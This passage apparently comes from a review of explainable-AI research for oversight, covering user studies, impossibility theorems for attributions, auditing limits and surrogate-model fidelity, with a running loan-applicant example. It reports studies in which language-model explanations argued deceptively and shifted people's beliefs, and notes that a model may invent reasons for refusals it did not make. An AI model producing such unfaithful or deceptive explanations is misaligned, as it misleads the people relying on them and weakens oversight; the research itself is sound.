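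### What readers see in bare numbers

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students from a university AI course with 53 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots trying to fetch supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. All three robots made the same moves, including failures, and only their explanations differed.

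One of three robots gave reasons for its moves in conversational English. Another only announced each move, for example "I will move right". The third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers, which were its learned estimates of how good each available move was. This robot always made the move with the highest number, but a viewer could not tell from the numbers why that move was better than the others.

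Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how intelligent and understandable they were. The robot that gave reasons ranked best overall. A language model had generated those reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud, so the ranking is evidence that they were plausible, not that they were faithful.

The students found the robot that announced its moves easier to understand than the one that displayed numbers, but they thought the one with numbers was more intelligent. Many expected the numbers to help them find faults, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. Only a few worked out that the highest number determined the move. People without an AI background were impressed by the numbers because they couldn't understand them, and one wrote, "I deemed it to be intelligent". Across all five qualities, the students' odds of ranking the numbers higher were 2.15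 times those of the other group.

One group consisted of students and the other of paid online workers, so they probably differed in more than their knowledge of AI, and this ratio can't be attributed to training alone. It does suggest that a developer's staff may find an explanation more informative than the case reviewers who will have to use it do. People without an AI background preferred the plain announcements to the numbers on every quality except intelligence, partly because the announcements confirmed that the robot was doing what it claimed.

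### Baseless explanations of song contest results

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people explanations unconnected to any model. They asked 80 participants to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them predictions from an AI system that supposedly knew only the artist, country and lyrics. The system did not exist, and the researchers had made half the predictions wrong.

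Half the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction. The researchers produced these by picking a line of the lyrics at random and prompting ChatGPT to explain how that line had led to the prediction. ChatGPT sometimes added details that the supposed system could not have had access to, such as the singer's emotional delivery. No participant pointed this out. Of the 23 who commented on how plausible the explanations were, 16 found them at least somewhat plausible, although five of those 16 thought the system had too little information to predict well.

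Finding an explanation plausible did not make people follow it. Participants in both groups switched to the system's answer only about 8% of the times it contradicted theirs. Seven people in the group with explanations switched at least once, and ten did in the group without. Those with explanations nevertheless reported slightly higher trust in the system, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. The study was small, with only 31 people completing the trust questionnaire, and the groups did not differ significantly in trust or switching. The study does show that readers can miss clear signs that an explanation is invented.

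### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

In the Eurovision study, people mostly kept to their first guess. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that people changed their judgments much more when the subject was news, in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only the label and others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is false because". An explanation counted as deceptive if it argued for the wrong label.

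A wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. This comparison is the most useful for oversight because it separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the wrong label.

Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, which is the result in the paper's title. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Part of this difference may be due to people's initial ratings. Someone who first rated a true headline 4.5 can move only half a point when an honest explanation supports it, but 3.5 points when a deceptive one contradicts it. Danry and colleagues also did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between labels with and without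 explanations.

Some expected defences against deceptive explanations did not work. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines when a deceptive explanation supported them. However, explanations of false headlines were less convincing when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. This had no significant effect for true headlines.

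These explanations were arguments about the world rather than accounts of how the system had reached its label. A language model's explanation of its own decision often reads like such an argument, but a loan officer can check it against the applicant's file. The participants had no comparable record to check, and they judged the explanations largely by how convincing they sounded.

### Confirmation bias

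Confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms, reviews earlier evidence that advice matching a person's first guess makes them more confident. People may discount advice that contradicts their first guess.

The interviews by Xuan and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with explanations. After participants had studied three explanations separately, they saw all of them together, which gave them enough information to correct their mistakes, but many stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive. One participant had wrongly ranked the inputs by the shape of the curves. When the attribution seemed to give the same ranking, this participant took the match as proof that the curves measured importance.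 Another couldn't make sense of the attribution and ignored it. A second, correct explanation can therefore strengthen a misreading of the first, though nine interviews are too few to establish how common this is.

In an exploratory analysis, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that how much attention people paid to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. If reviewers mostly skim explanations of outputs they agree with, they will miss cases where the system is right for a bad reason.

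Prior beliefs only partly explain how people respond to explanations. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) had people classify news with the help of a language model, and found that their political leanings had little effect on their decisions. In their comments, 35% agreed with the model's reasoning and only 8% strongly disagreed. The researchers suggest that the explanations shaped how people understood the task. Many of Danry's participants also changed the rating they had given before seeing any explanation.

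### Which remedies have worked

Written training has a poor record in these studies. All of Kaur's participants had access to a tutorial, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study had no comparison group without a tutorial, so the tutorials may still have helped a little. Danry and colleagues found that invalid explanations of false headlines were less convincing, so they propose teaching people to spot invalid arguments. They did not test this training, and it would not help when an argument is valid but its premises are false.

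Theory supports showing readers the foil, the alternative with which an explanation contrasts the AI's decision. But Jacovi and Goldberg only illustrate their contrastive highlights with examples, which can't establish whether readers who see the foil draw the right conclusions.

In Xuan's interviews, more explanations did not reliably correct misreadings, even when participants could ask a chatbot questions and it chose a suitable explanation in reply. One participant read about feature attribution and still believed that the inputs changed in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had given the right information but had not pointed out what was wrong with the participant's earlier inference.

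Xuan and colleagues therefore built a version of the chatbot that explains the limits of an explanation when they become relevant. If someone tries to judge an input's importance from a curve, the chatbot explains that the curve shows how the score responds to changes in that input, not how much it contributed to the current score. It then provides an attribution, which does show that contribution. The design draws on research that found that identifying a mistake and supplying the correct answer together helps people give up misconceptions.

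In an online study with 316 participants, this version made people significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support, for both attributions and curves. It has the best direct evidence of the remedies considered here. But it depends on the reader asking a question that reveals the misunderstanding, so a case reviewer who is sure she has understood the chart may never receive the correction.

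## What an explanation tells someone who cannot examine the system

Even a reader who makes none of these mistakes can learn only as much as the explanation supports. Loan applicants and many outside auditors receive an output and an explanation of it, but they cannot run the model on other inputs, so they have to infer the rest of its behaviour from what they were given.

### Two models that fit the same explanation

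The loan applicant from earlier has an income of 3 and debts of 2, in units of 10,000 euros. She scores 0, and the lender approves people who score at least 1. The lender might explain the refusal with a gradient, telling her that at her current income, the score rises by 2 points per unit of extra income. She has a job offer that pays 40,000 euros and wants to know whether taking it would get her the loan.

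If the slope stays the same, her score at income x is

2(x − 3)

which gives 2 at an income of 4, so the lender would approve her. But the model could also be

2(x − 3) − 10(x − 3)²

This formula gives the same score and slope at an income of 3, but a score of −8 at an income of 4. Its highest value at any income is 0.1, so no pay rise would get her the loan. The two models have the same output and explanation for her, but lead to opposite decisions once she takes the job.

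A bound on the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, would settle the matter. If the second derivative always stays between −1 and 1, the score at an income of 4 can differ from the straight line's prediction of 2 by at most ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5. The score must then be between 1.5 and 2.5, which means approval. This bound excludes the second model, whose second derivative is −20.

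### A test for informativeness

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general test. It has four steps:

1. List every function that the model could be, given what the recipient already knows about it.
2. Keep the functions that give the output the recipient saw.
3. Of these, keep the functions that would also have received the same explanation.
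4. Compare the complexity of the sets from steps 2 and 3. The explanation is informative if the set from step 3 is strictly less complex.

An explanation can rule out some functions and still tell the applicant little about the model. A decision tree, for example, gives the same score to whole blocks of cases, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the applicant knows that the model is a shallow tree, a gradient of zero rules out only the trees that split exactly at her values. The remaining trees could score everyone else in almost any way.

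The measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can match random labels. Pick n cases at random and toss a coin for each, labelling it +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the function in the set whose outputs best match these meaningless labels. In symbols, the complexity is

R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where the σᵢ are the labels and E is the average over many repetitions. A set that can match any labels is too flexible for its members to have much in common.

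Suppose the applicant knows that the score is a straight line in income, with a slope between −5 and 5, and that the only random case is someone with an income of 4. Lines through her score of 0 can reach 5 or −5 at that income, to match either result of the coin flip, so the complexity is 5. Once she learns that the slope is 2, only one line is possible. It gives 2 for both heads and tails, so its matches and mismatches average out to 0, and the explanation is highly informative. If the score could instead be any smooth curve between −5 and 5, learning the slope at her income of 3 would not change the complexity, because a curve with that slope can still bend sharply enough to get arbitrarily close to 5 or −5 at an income of 4.

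The test is stricter than faithfulness. "We refused you because your score was below 1" is faithful but fails, because it excludes only functions that the refusal had already excluded. A plausible story that the lender invented without looking at the model also fails. Passing the test doesn't make an explanation informative about anything beyond the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful account of an accurate model does not establish how the world works.

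### Which explanations pass

Günther and colleagues applied the test to gradients, interventional SHAP values, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a rule that covers the case being explained, such as "income below 35,000 euros and debts above 15,000", together with its precision, the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
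|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The slope is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP values | Any decision tree, however deep | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Any decision tree, however deep | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | The model is any decision tree |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Any decision tree or smooth function | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the score changes at a limited rate and the recipient also learns the new score |
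| Nearest counterfactual | – | The model is any decision tree or smooth function |

The proof for gradients mirrors the applicant's situation. It starts with the smooth function that best matches the random labels and changes it only in a tiny region around her, so that it has the right slope there. Almost certainly, none of the random cases falls in that region, so the changed function matches the labels as well as the original did.

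The SHAP result is more surprising, because SHAP values depend on the model's behaviour across much of the data. But once the average output is fixed, they depend only on cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If incomes and debts vary continuously, almost nobody does, so a deep enough tree can produce the right SHAP values for her and still match any labels for other people. This remains true for models that add up one curve per input, even though SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly in those models. If the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, the height of the income curve at 30,000 euros does not constrain its height at 31,000.

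Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are more informative because they cover a region of inputs. If the nearest input with a different outcome is 0.4 away from the applicant's, every closer input must have the same outcome as the applicant's. But counterfactual software usually searches for a nearby input that changes the outcome, without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

Günther and colleagues conclude that recipients can't deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations unless the developer vouches for the simplicity of the model or the stability of the explanation. They find it hard to imagine that such explanations could satisfy the AI Act. That conclusion is too strong for counterfactual explanations. By their standard, "With 5,000 euros more income, you would have got the loan" is uninformative, because knowing one more of the model's outputs hardly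 narrows down the set of possible models. But if the statement is true, the applicant knows a change that would have got her approved, which may be all she wanted to know. She can't conclude that 6,000 euros more would also have worked.

### What attributions cannot reveal

The test covers everything a recipient might learn from an explanation, whereas *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers specific tasks, such as finding out whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. Its main theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the reference score. Linear here means that if the model adds up a separate function of each input, each contribution depends only on that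 input's function.

Suppose an overseer adopts some rule for reading attributions, for example that a negative contribution from income means the applicant needs a higher income. Let the specificity be the rule's chance of a correct answer when the score rises with income near the applicant, and the sensitivity its chance when the score falls. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

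specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A perfect rule would reach 2, but tossing a coin already reaches 1 without looking at the attribution.

There are two conditions. The first is that the input varies continuously around the case and some of the reference data lies outside the neighbourhood the overseer is asking about. The second is that the model comes from a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition but linear models don't, which is why SHAP and Integrated Gradients work well on linear models.

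The applicant's case shows why the theorem holds. Her income of 3 contributed −4 compared with the average approved applicant at the city branch, whose income is 5. For a model that adds up one function per input, this number depends only on the income function's values at 3 and 5. The function 2(x − 3) is 0 at 3 and 4 at 5, so it produces the −4. A function that is 1 at an income of 2.5, falls steadily to −1 at 3.5, and then climbs to 4 at 5 has the same values at 3 and 5, so it also produces −4. Under the second function, a small pay rise would lower her score, and the lender would have approved her if she had earned 5,000 euros less.

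A contribution of zero is equally ambiguous. In research on the entry criteria for cancer trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem assumes inputs with more than a few possible values, so it does not strictly cover criteria that a trial either applies or doesn't. But the inference can fail for these criteria too. If a criterion adds 1 on its own and subtracts 1 alongside another criterion, its Shapley value is zero even though it has an effect in both cases.

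Bilodeau and colleagues prove that an overseer can always use a plain gradient to tell whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in an input. This is compatible with the finding that gradients aren't informative about smooth functions in general, because how small the change must be depends on the model. For the model that gives −8 at an income of 4, the gradient correctly shows that a tiny pay rise helps, but beyond 1,000 euros any further rise lowers the score.

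Attributions can fail even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that an attribution that gives each input its own number cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also reports a positive result for attributions that give one number to a whole group.

### Do they fail in practice?

A theorem about the worst model in a class may have little to do with the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this concern with a family of very simple one-input models, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with suitable reference data, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models.

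The researchers also ran experiments on five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three collections of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and picked 20 test cases. For each case, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether someone could tell from the attributions if raising the input was better than lowering it, and if the model was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

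The experiments are good evidence against reading an attribution as advice on what to change, as some of Xuan's participants did. They are weaker evidence against attributions themselves, since SHAP isn't designed to measure the effect of a small change. The image results also concern single pixels, which few people would want to ask about.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. For models whose output can't change faster than a known rate, they calculate how many runs this takes. In one example, the overseer wants to know if changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for a single input. But an applicant can't run the model even five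 times, and an auditor can do so only if the company allows it.

### Explanations from an opponent

The lender described so far does its best to explain its decisions. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish this cooperative setting from an adversarial one, where the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. The setting is cooperative when developers debug their own model, and largely cooperative when a company explains its skin cancer detection software to the doctors who use it. It is adversarial when a lender has refused an applicant, because she may use the explanation to contest the decision, and the lender benefits from an explanation that gives her no grounds to do so.

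The lender can give an explanation that suits it without lying, because it chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and, to some extent, the model itself, and each choice has several defensible options. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German loan data that Krishna and colleagues also used. A lender could truthfully report any of them, and would have no reason to pick one that mentions a sensitive characteristic.

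Choosing a different model can also change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees) made the same prediction 94% of the time, but SHAP gave different explanations even in a case where they agreed. For a typical loan applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model also worked for another that had made the same decision. An examiner who objected to the explanation would have to show that the lender should have used the other model, even though both were about equally accurate.

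Earlier research that Bordt and colleagues cite also shows that providers can deliberately manipulate explanations. But their ordinary discretion over explanations is harder to deal with, because an examiner who reads the company's code will find nothing improper.

People face a similar problem with human experts, whose stated reasons may be selective too. Bordt and colleagues suggest that trust in an expert grows through repeated exchanges, in which others can test the reasons and a false one damages the expert's reputation. An applicant usually gets only one explanation and can't test it. A loan officer who uses the same system every day is in a better position, at least if she later learns which borrowers repaid their loans.

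### Does access make the explanation redundant?

An applicant could ask an outside examiner to check the explanation for her. At a minimum, the examiner needs to submit test cases and see the resulting decisions and explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that someone with this much access no longer needs the explanations. The examiner can design her own tests instead of relying on explanations the company designed. To find out whether the lender discriminates by postcode, she can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, or compare approval rates across groups in a dataset she chooses.

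Even with full access to the code and the training data, the examiner could confirm only that the company had implemented its method properly and hadn't manipulated the results. If several reasonable methods gave different answers, she would still have no basis for calling one of them correct, and she could again learn more by testing the system herself.

This argument is persuasive for an examiner who wants to know how the system behaves, although an explanation might suggest where to begin testing when there are too many combinations of inputs to try them all. Bordt and colleagues leave open which legally relevant properties an examiner can establish by submitting cases. The argument is less persuasive when the explanation itself is in dispute. In the case of CK, the Austrian phone customer, the court had to decide whether the firm had properly explained its decision, which it could not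 do without considering the explanation.

### Auditing explanations from past cases

Auditors often can't submit their own cases. They may have only a sample of past decisions and their explanations, or letters that applicants have pooled. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how much auditors can learn from such a collection.

The auditor treats a local explanation as a simple rule that imitates the model within a region around the case. An anchor is already such a rule, and a gradient or a LIME explanation implies one, as a straight-line approximation that holds nearby. The auditor finds the other people in the sample who fall in the region and checks whether the rule gives the decisions they actually received. If it often doesn't, the explanation is a bad description of the model. The auditor uses these checks to estimate how many of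 the company's explanations are bad in this sense.

The difficulty is finding enough other people in the region. Let λ be the smallest share of the population that falls in any explanation's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs a sample of at least roughly 1/λ cases. With a much smaller sample, for some model and some set of explanations, any auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of giving a seriously wrong estimate. They also describe a method that works with a large enough sample, and the sample size it needs grows at the same rate as 1/λ.

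These regions can be tiny when a model has many inputs. Suppose a region covers a tenth of the population on each input and the inputs are independent. With two inputs, one person in 100 falls in the region, so 10,000 past cases contain about 100 comparable people. With ten inputs, only one person in ten billion falls in it.

The company could give explanations that cover larger regions, but then the simple rules may stop being accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For any case on the outer sphere, a straight-line explanation either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is about one case in 1.2 billion. The example is artificial, but Bhattacharjee and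 von Luxburg expect the same problem with real images, where an explanation of one photograph hardly ever applies to another.

They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could do so. The outlook is better for simple tables of data, where they say anchors can be auditable. The framework does not cover SHAP, because Shapley values come with no region or rule to compare with other people's decisions. Even a successful audit shows only that the rules match nearby decisions, and the rules could still mislead in other ways.

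A false explanation can be easier to expose than these results suggest if it makes a broad enough claim. If a lender says it refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income, a single approved applicant with debts above that limit disproves it. Broad claims are informative and relatively easy to check, but a provider that wants to avoid being contradicted has good reason not to make them.

### Are the classes of models too wide?

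The negative results of Günther and colleagues assume that the recipient knows almost nothing about the model, not even a limit on its size. Real models have such limits. For example, a lender's decision trees have some maximum depth, and Günther and colleagues found that SHAP values are informative in that case. But their test for informativeness counts any reduction in complexity, however small, so an explanation that passes may still reveal very little.

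In the applicant's example, let B be the largest absolute value the second derivative can have. Her score at an income of 4 then lies between 2 − B/2 and 2 + B/2. B must be at most 2 for her to tell from the gradient whether the new job would get her the loan. If B is 20, the gradient is still technically informative, but her score could be anywhere from −8 to 12. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how informative an explanation is, or how much information people need in practice.

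Another objection is that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, so it shouldn't be judged by what it reveals about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods also examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, so their results should narrow down what that behaviour could be. How people use explanations also supports this reply. For example, an applicant who suspects her postcode counted against her wants to know what the model would have done with a different postcode, which is a question about another input.

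### Guarantees and larger collections

One remedy is for the provider to add a guarantee of stability, which states how far the explanation can change within a given distance of the case. Günther and colleagues show that with this guarantee, gradients become informative about any smooth function with a limited slope. The bound on the second derivative gave the applicant such a guarantee. Providing one may not require a much worse model, because some image classifiers combine high accuracy with low curvature, according to research they cite.

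In an adversarial setting, however, the guarantee is another of the lender's claims that she can't check. An outside auditor with access to the model could check it. If the auditor established a bound that held for all applicants, each of them could use it to interpret their own explanation without access to the model. The auditor's access would then serve a purpose that testing decisions doesn't, but only if the bound was tight enough to answer the applicants' questions.

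Collecting many explanations is the other obvious remedy. Günther and colleagues expect that a large number could reveal, for example, that a model relies on a discriminatory input, but they leave the proof to future work. They also argue that if each explanation is uninformative, so is the whole collection. This clearly holds for the set of all smooth functions, because a smooth curve can accommodate a thousand points as easily as one. It isn't obvious for narrower sets, where two explanations that are uninformative separately can be decisive when combined.

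An auditor who has a collection of explanations also has the decisions they explain, and the decisions may be better evidence. With thousands of past cases, the auditor can compare how often a lender refused similar applicants from different postcodes, whatever reasons it gave them.

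## Explanations computed on something other than the deployed system

A lender can compute an explanation correctly and still describe the wrong system, because the software that explains decisions is often separate from the software that makes them. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines explainability in a way that allows one system to explain another. An overseer therefore also has to ask whether the explanation describes the deployed system or a stand-in, such as a simplified copy of the model.

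### Simple imitations

One way to explain a model that nobody can read is to train a readable one to copy it. A lender, for example, can run its model on past applications, record the decisions and fit a short list of rules that predicts them. The explanation then describes those rules, so it leaves out anything the original model does that the rules can't express.

The usual measure of an imitation is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the model:

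fidelity = (cases with the same decision) / (all cases)

Suppose an imitation agrees with the model on 95% of 10,000 decisions. The other 500 applicants get an explanation based on a rule that would have decided their case the other way. These 500 probably won't fall evenly across all applicants, because a small difference between two models matters most near the threshold. They might look like this:

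| Applicants | Decisions | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the threshold | 9,000 | 100 | 98.9% |
| Near the threshold | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The overall fidelity is still 95%, but the explanation explains the wrong decision in two out of five of the cases that people are most likely to contest. Even an imitation that has learned nothing can have high fidelity. If the lender approves 95% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" has 95% fidelity and gets every refusal wrong.

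Local imitations, such as the linear models that LIME fits, have a similar weakness. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) measures their fidelity on 1,000 random points near the case. If the applicant is far below the threshold, the model may refuse all of those points, and a rule that refuses everybody would then match it perfectly. One variant of the method, BorderLIME, therefore searches outwards from the applicant until the decision changes, and explains the model there. The linear model then has a change in the decision to describe, but the explanation is about a hypothetical applicant at the border.

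A case reviewer can catch some of these failures by asking what the imitation would have decided in that case, and setting the explanation aside if it differs from the model's decision. An auditor can ask how often the imitation agrees with the model on refusals and on cases near the threshold. Neither check shows whether the imitation bases its decisions on the same inputs as the model.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

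That last problem is central to the best-known argument against explaining unreadable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read directly. Explanations of unreadable models "must be wrong", she writes, because an imitation that matched the model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. If an imitation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a reader who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust any of them.

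Her main example is predicting recidivism, meaning whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most such models use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but not race itself. An imitation of such a model could therefore predict its outputs fairly well with a rule such as "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." The rule would have high fidelity but give a reason that the model never used.

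Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica treated an explanation of its own model as an explanation of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the model's predictions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history. Her objection shows that the linear model was poor evidence of how COMPAS computes its score. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a score can disadvantage a racial group without using race as an input.

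A narrow explanation of a model's decision can be incomplete without being false. For example, "With 5,000 euros more income, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true without reproducing the model. The claim that explanations must be wrong is therefore too broad, although it holds for explanations that imitate the whole model.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth for data with meaningful columns, such as credit files. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts recidivism as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If 1% of entries were wrong, about 73% of forms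 with that many factors would contain at least one mistake, while a wrong age would be easy to spot in the three-rule model.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts much of Rudin's criticism but argues that her remedy no longer fits many systems, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He proposes using the language model to extract facts from a file, then using a Bayesian network, a readable diagram of how facts affect each other's probabilities, to draw conclusions from them. If the facts did not fit together, the network would send them back to be rechecked. The problem would remain in the extraction step, where the language model could misread the file for reasons that nobody can inspect. Leonelli calls the translation between text and network the most uncertain part of the design. He illustrates the design with a benefits case but has not tested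 it.

Many models can fit the same data about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. This helps Rudin's case, because one of those models may be simple. But it also means that the reasons an applicant gets from a readable model depend partly on which model the lender happened to pick. Bordt and colleagues' loan data showed this dependence for counterfactuals, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports it for tree-based and linear models. A readable model ensures that an applicant gets the reasons of the model used to judge her, but an equally accurate model might have had different ones.

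*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends training several models and reporting how much their attributions vary, for example by how often each input appears among the most important. This helps show which reasons the data support. But if only one of the models makes the decisions, the average attribution doesn't describe the deployed system. It does so only if the lender also combines the models' predictions, which the paper suggests as an option.

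### Earlier and later versions

Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive, so an explanation may describe a version that is no longer in use, or one that was not yet in use when the lender made the decision. The explanation then leaves out whatever changed between versions, and even a small change can matter.

In the loan example, the score was 2 × income − 3 × debts, the threshold was 1, and the applicant needed 5,000 euros more income. Suppose she gets the pay rise, but the lender has since retrained the model, and the score is now 1.9 × income − 2.9 × debts. With her new income of 3.5 and unchanged debts of 2, she scores 0.85, so the lender refuses her again.

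*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a measure of how far an attribution drifts over K successive versions of a model:

Δ(x) = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ d(Aₖ, Aₖ₊₁)

Here Aₖ is the attribution for case x from version k, and d is the distance between two attributions. With the city branch as the reference, the applicant's original contributions were −4 for income and −1.5 for debts. The new model changes them to −3.8 and −1.45, a straight-line distance of only about 0.21, and income still ranks first. Yet the advice to earn 5,000 euros more became false, so low drift in one kind of explanation doesn't guarantee that another kind still holds.

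Counterfactuals are fragile because the smallest change that would alter the decision puts the applicant right at the threshold. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues retrained neural networks with a new random seed or with one training example left out, then checked whether counterfactuals from the original network still produced the intended outcome. In the worst case, they failed 94% of the time.

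Recommending a larger change is an effective remedy for a linear model, which has only one boundary between approval and refusal. But a neural network can have several boundaries, so moving away from one may bring the applicant closer to another. In all but one comparison in these experiments, the size of the recommended change explained only about 5% of the variation in failure rates. Black and colleagues had more success by searching for points where the network was confident and its output changed slowly nearby.

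Other researchers have tried to keep the advice valid when the model changes. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) proposes a stability measure for identifying counterfactuals that will probably remain valid after an ordinary update. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) argues that this protects against only a single limited change, and proposes repairing existing counterfactuals each time the model changes. A repaired explanation comes too late for someone who has already followed the old one. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) addresses this problem by having the lender account for its past advice when it retrains the model.

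Attributions also change when a model is retrained, but some of the change comes from the explanation software. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two sources by first varying the random training seed with the SHAP settings fixed, then keeping one trained model and giving SHAP different samples of 100 reference cases. They used five runs for each comparison. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling the reference cases on smaller datasets, such as the 988 German loan applicants, while resampling caused more on the two datasets with about 45,000 people. For one German applicant whom the model confidently refused, two SHAP runs on the same model had none of their top three inputs in common.

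A reviewer who sees a new main reason after an update therefore can't conclude that the model has changed. As a control, someone needs to rerun the explanation several times on the old version. Straight-line distance is also a poor measure here, because Hwang and colleagues found that it could be small even when the top-ranked inputs had changed.

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) proposes checking an update by subtracting the old version's attributions from the new version's and comparing the result with the change in output. In five of its 45 comparisons, the ten most important inputs stayed the same, but some of these updates, such as a different way of searching for the same nearest neighbours, shouldn't affect the output anyway. The three datasets are small standard examples, so the study shows how to do the check more than how much real updates matter.

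### The model without the rest of the system

Explanation software often needs only the model, so people can easily leave out the rest of the system, such as the lender's bankruptcy rule. A reviewer can catch the omission by checking whether the explained score leads to the actual decision under the current threshold. If it doesn't, another part of the system decided the case. If the rule applied but the score was also too low, the check won't catch the omission, because either one would have led to a refusal.

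An explanation of a model's output can leave out the human part of a decision. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to factor in themselves, and that many judges may not know this. An explanation of the COMPAS score would not show a defendant how the judge combined it with the seriousness of the crime.

A filter may replace a language model's answer with a refusal before anyone sees it. If a loan officer then asks the model why it refused, the model may give a reason for a refusal it did not make. Missing documents can also change the result. A model that recommended refusal after retrieving the lender's policy on short residence may recommend approval when an auditor reruns the application without that policy. The application form is the same in both runs, so the auditor would need to compare the exact text the model received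 to find the difference.

The gap is wider for agents, language models that take a series of actions with tools. *From Features to Actions* (2026) contrasts a single prediction, y = f(x), with an agent's trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

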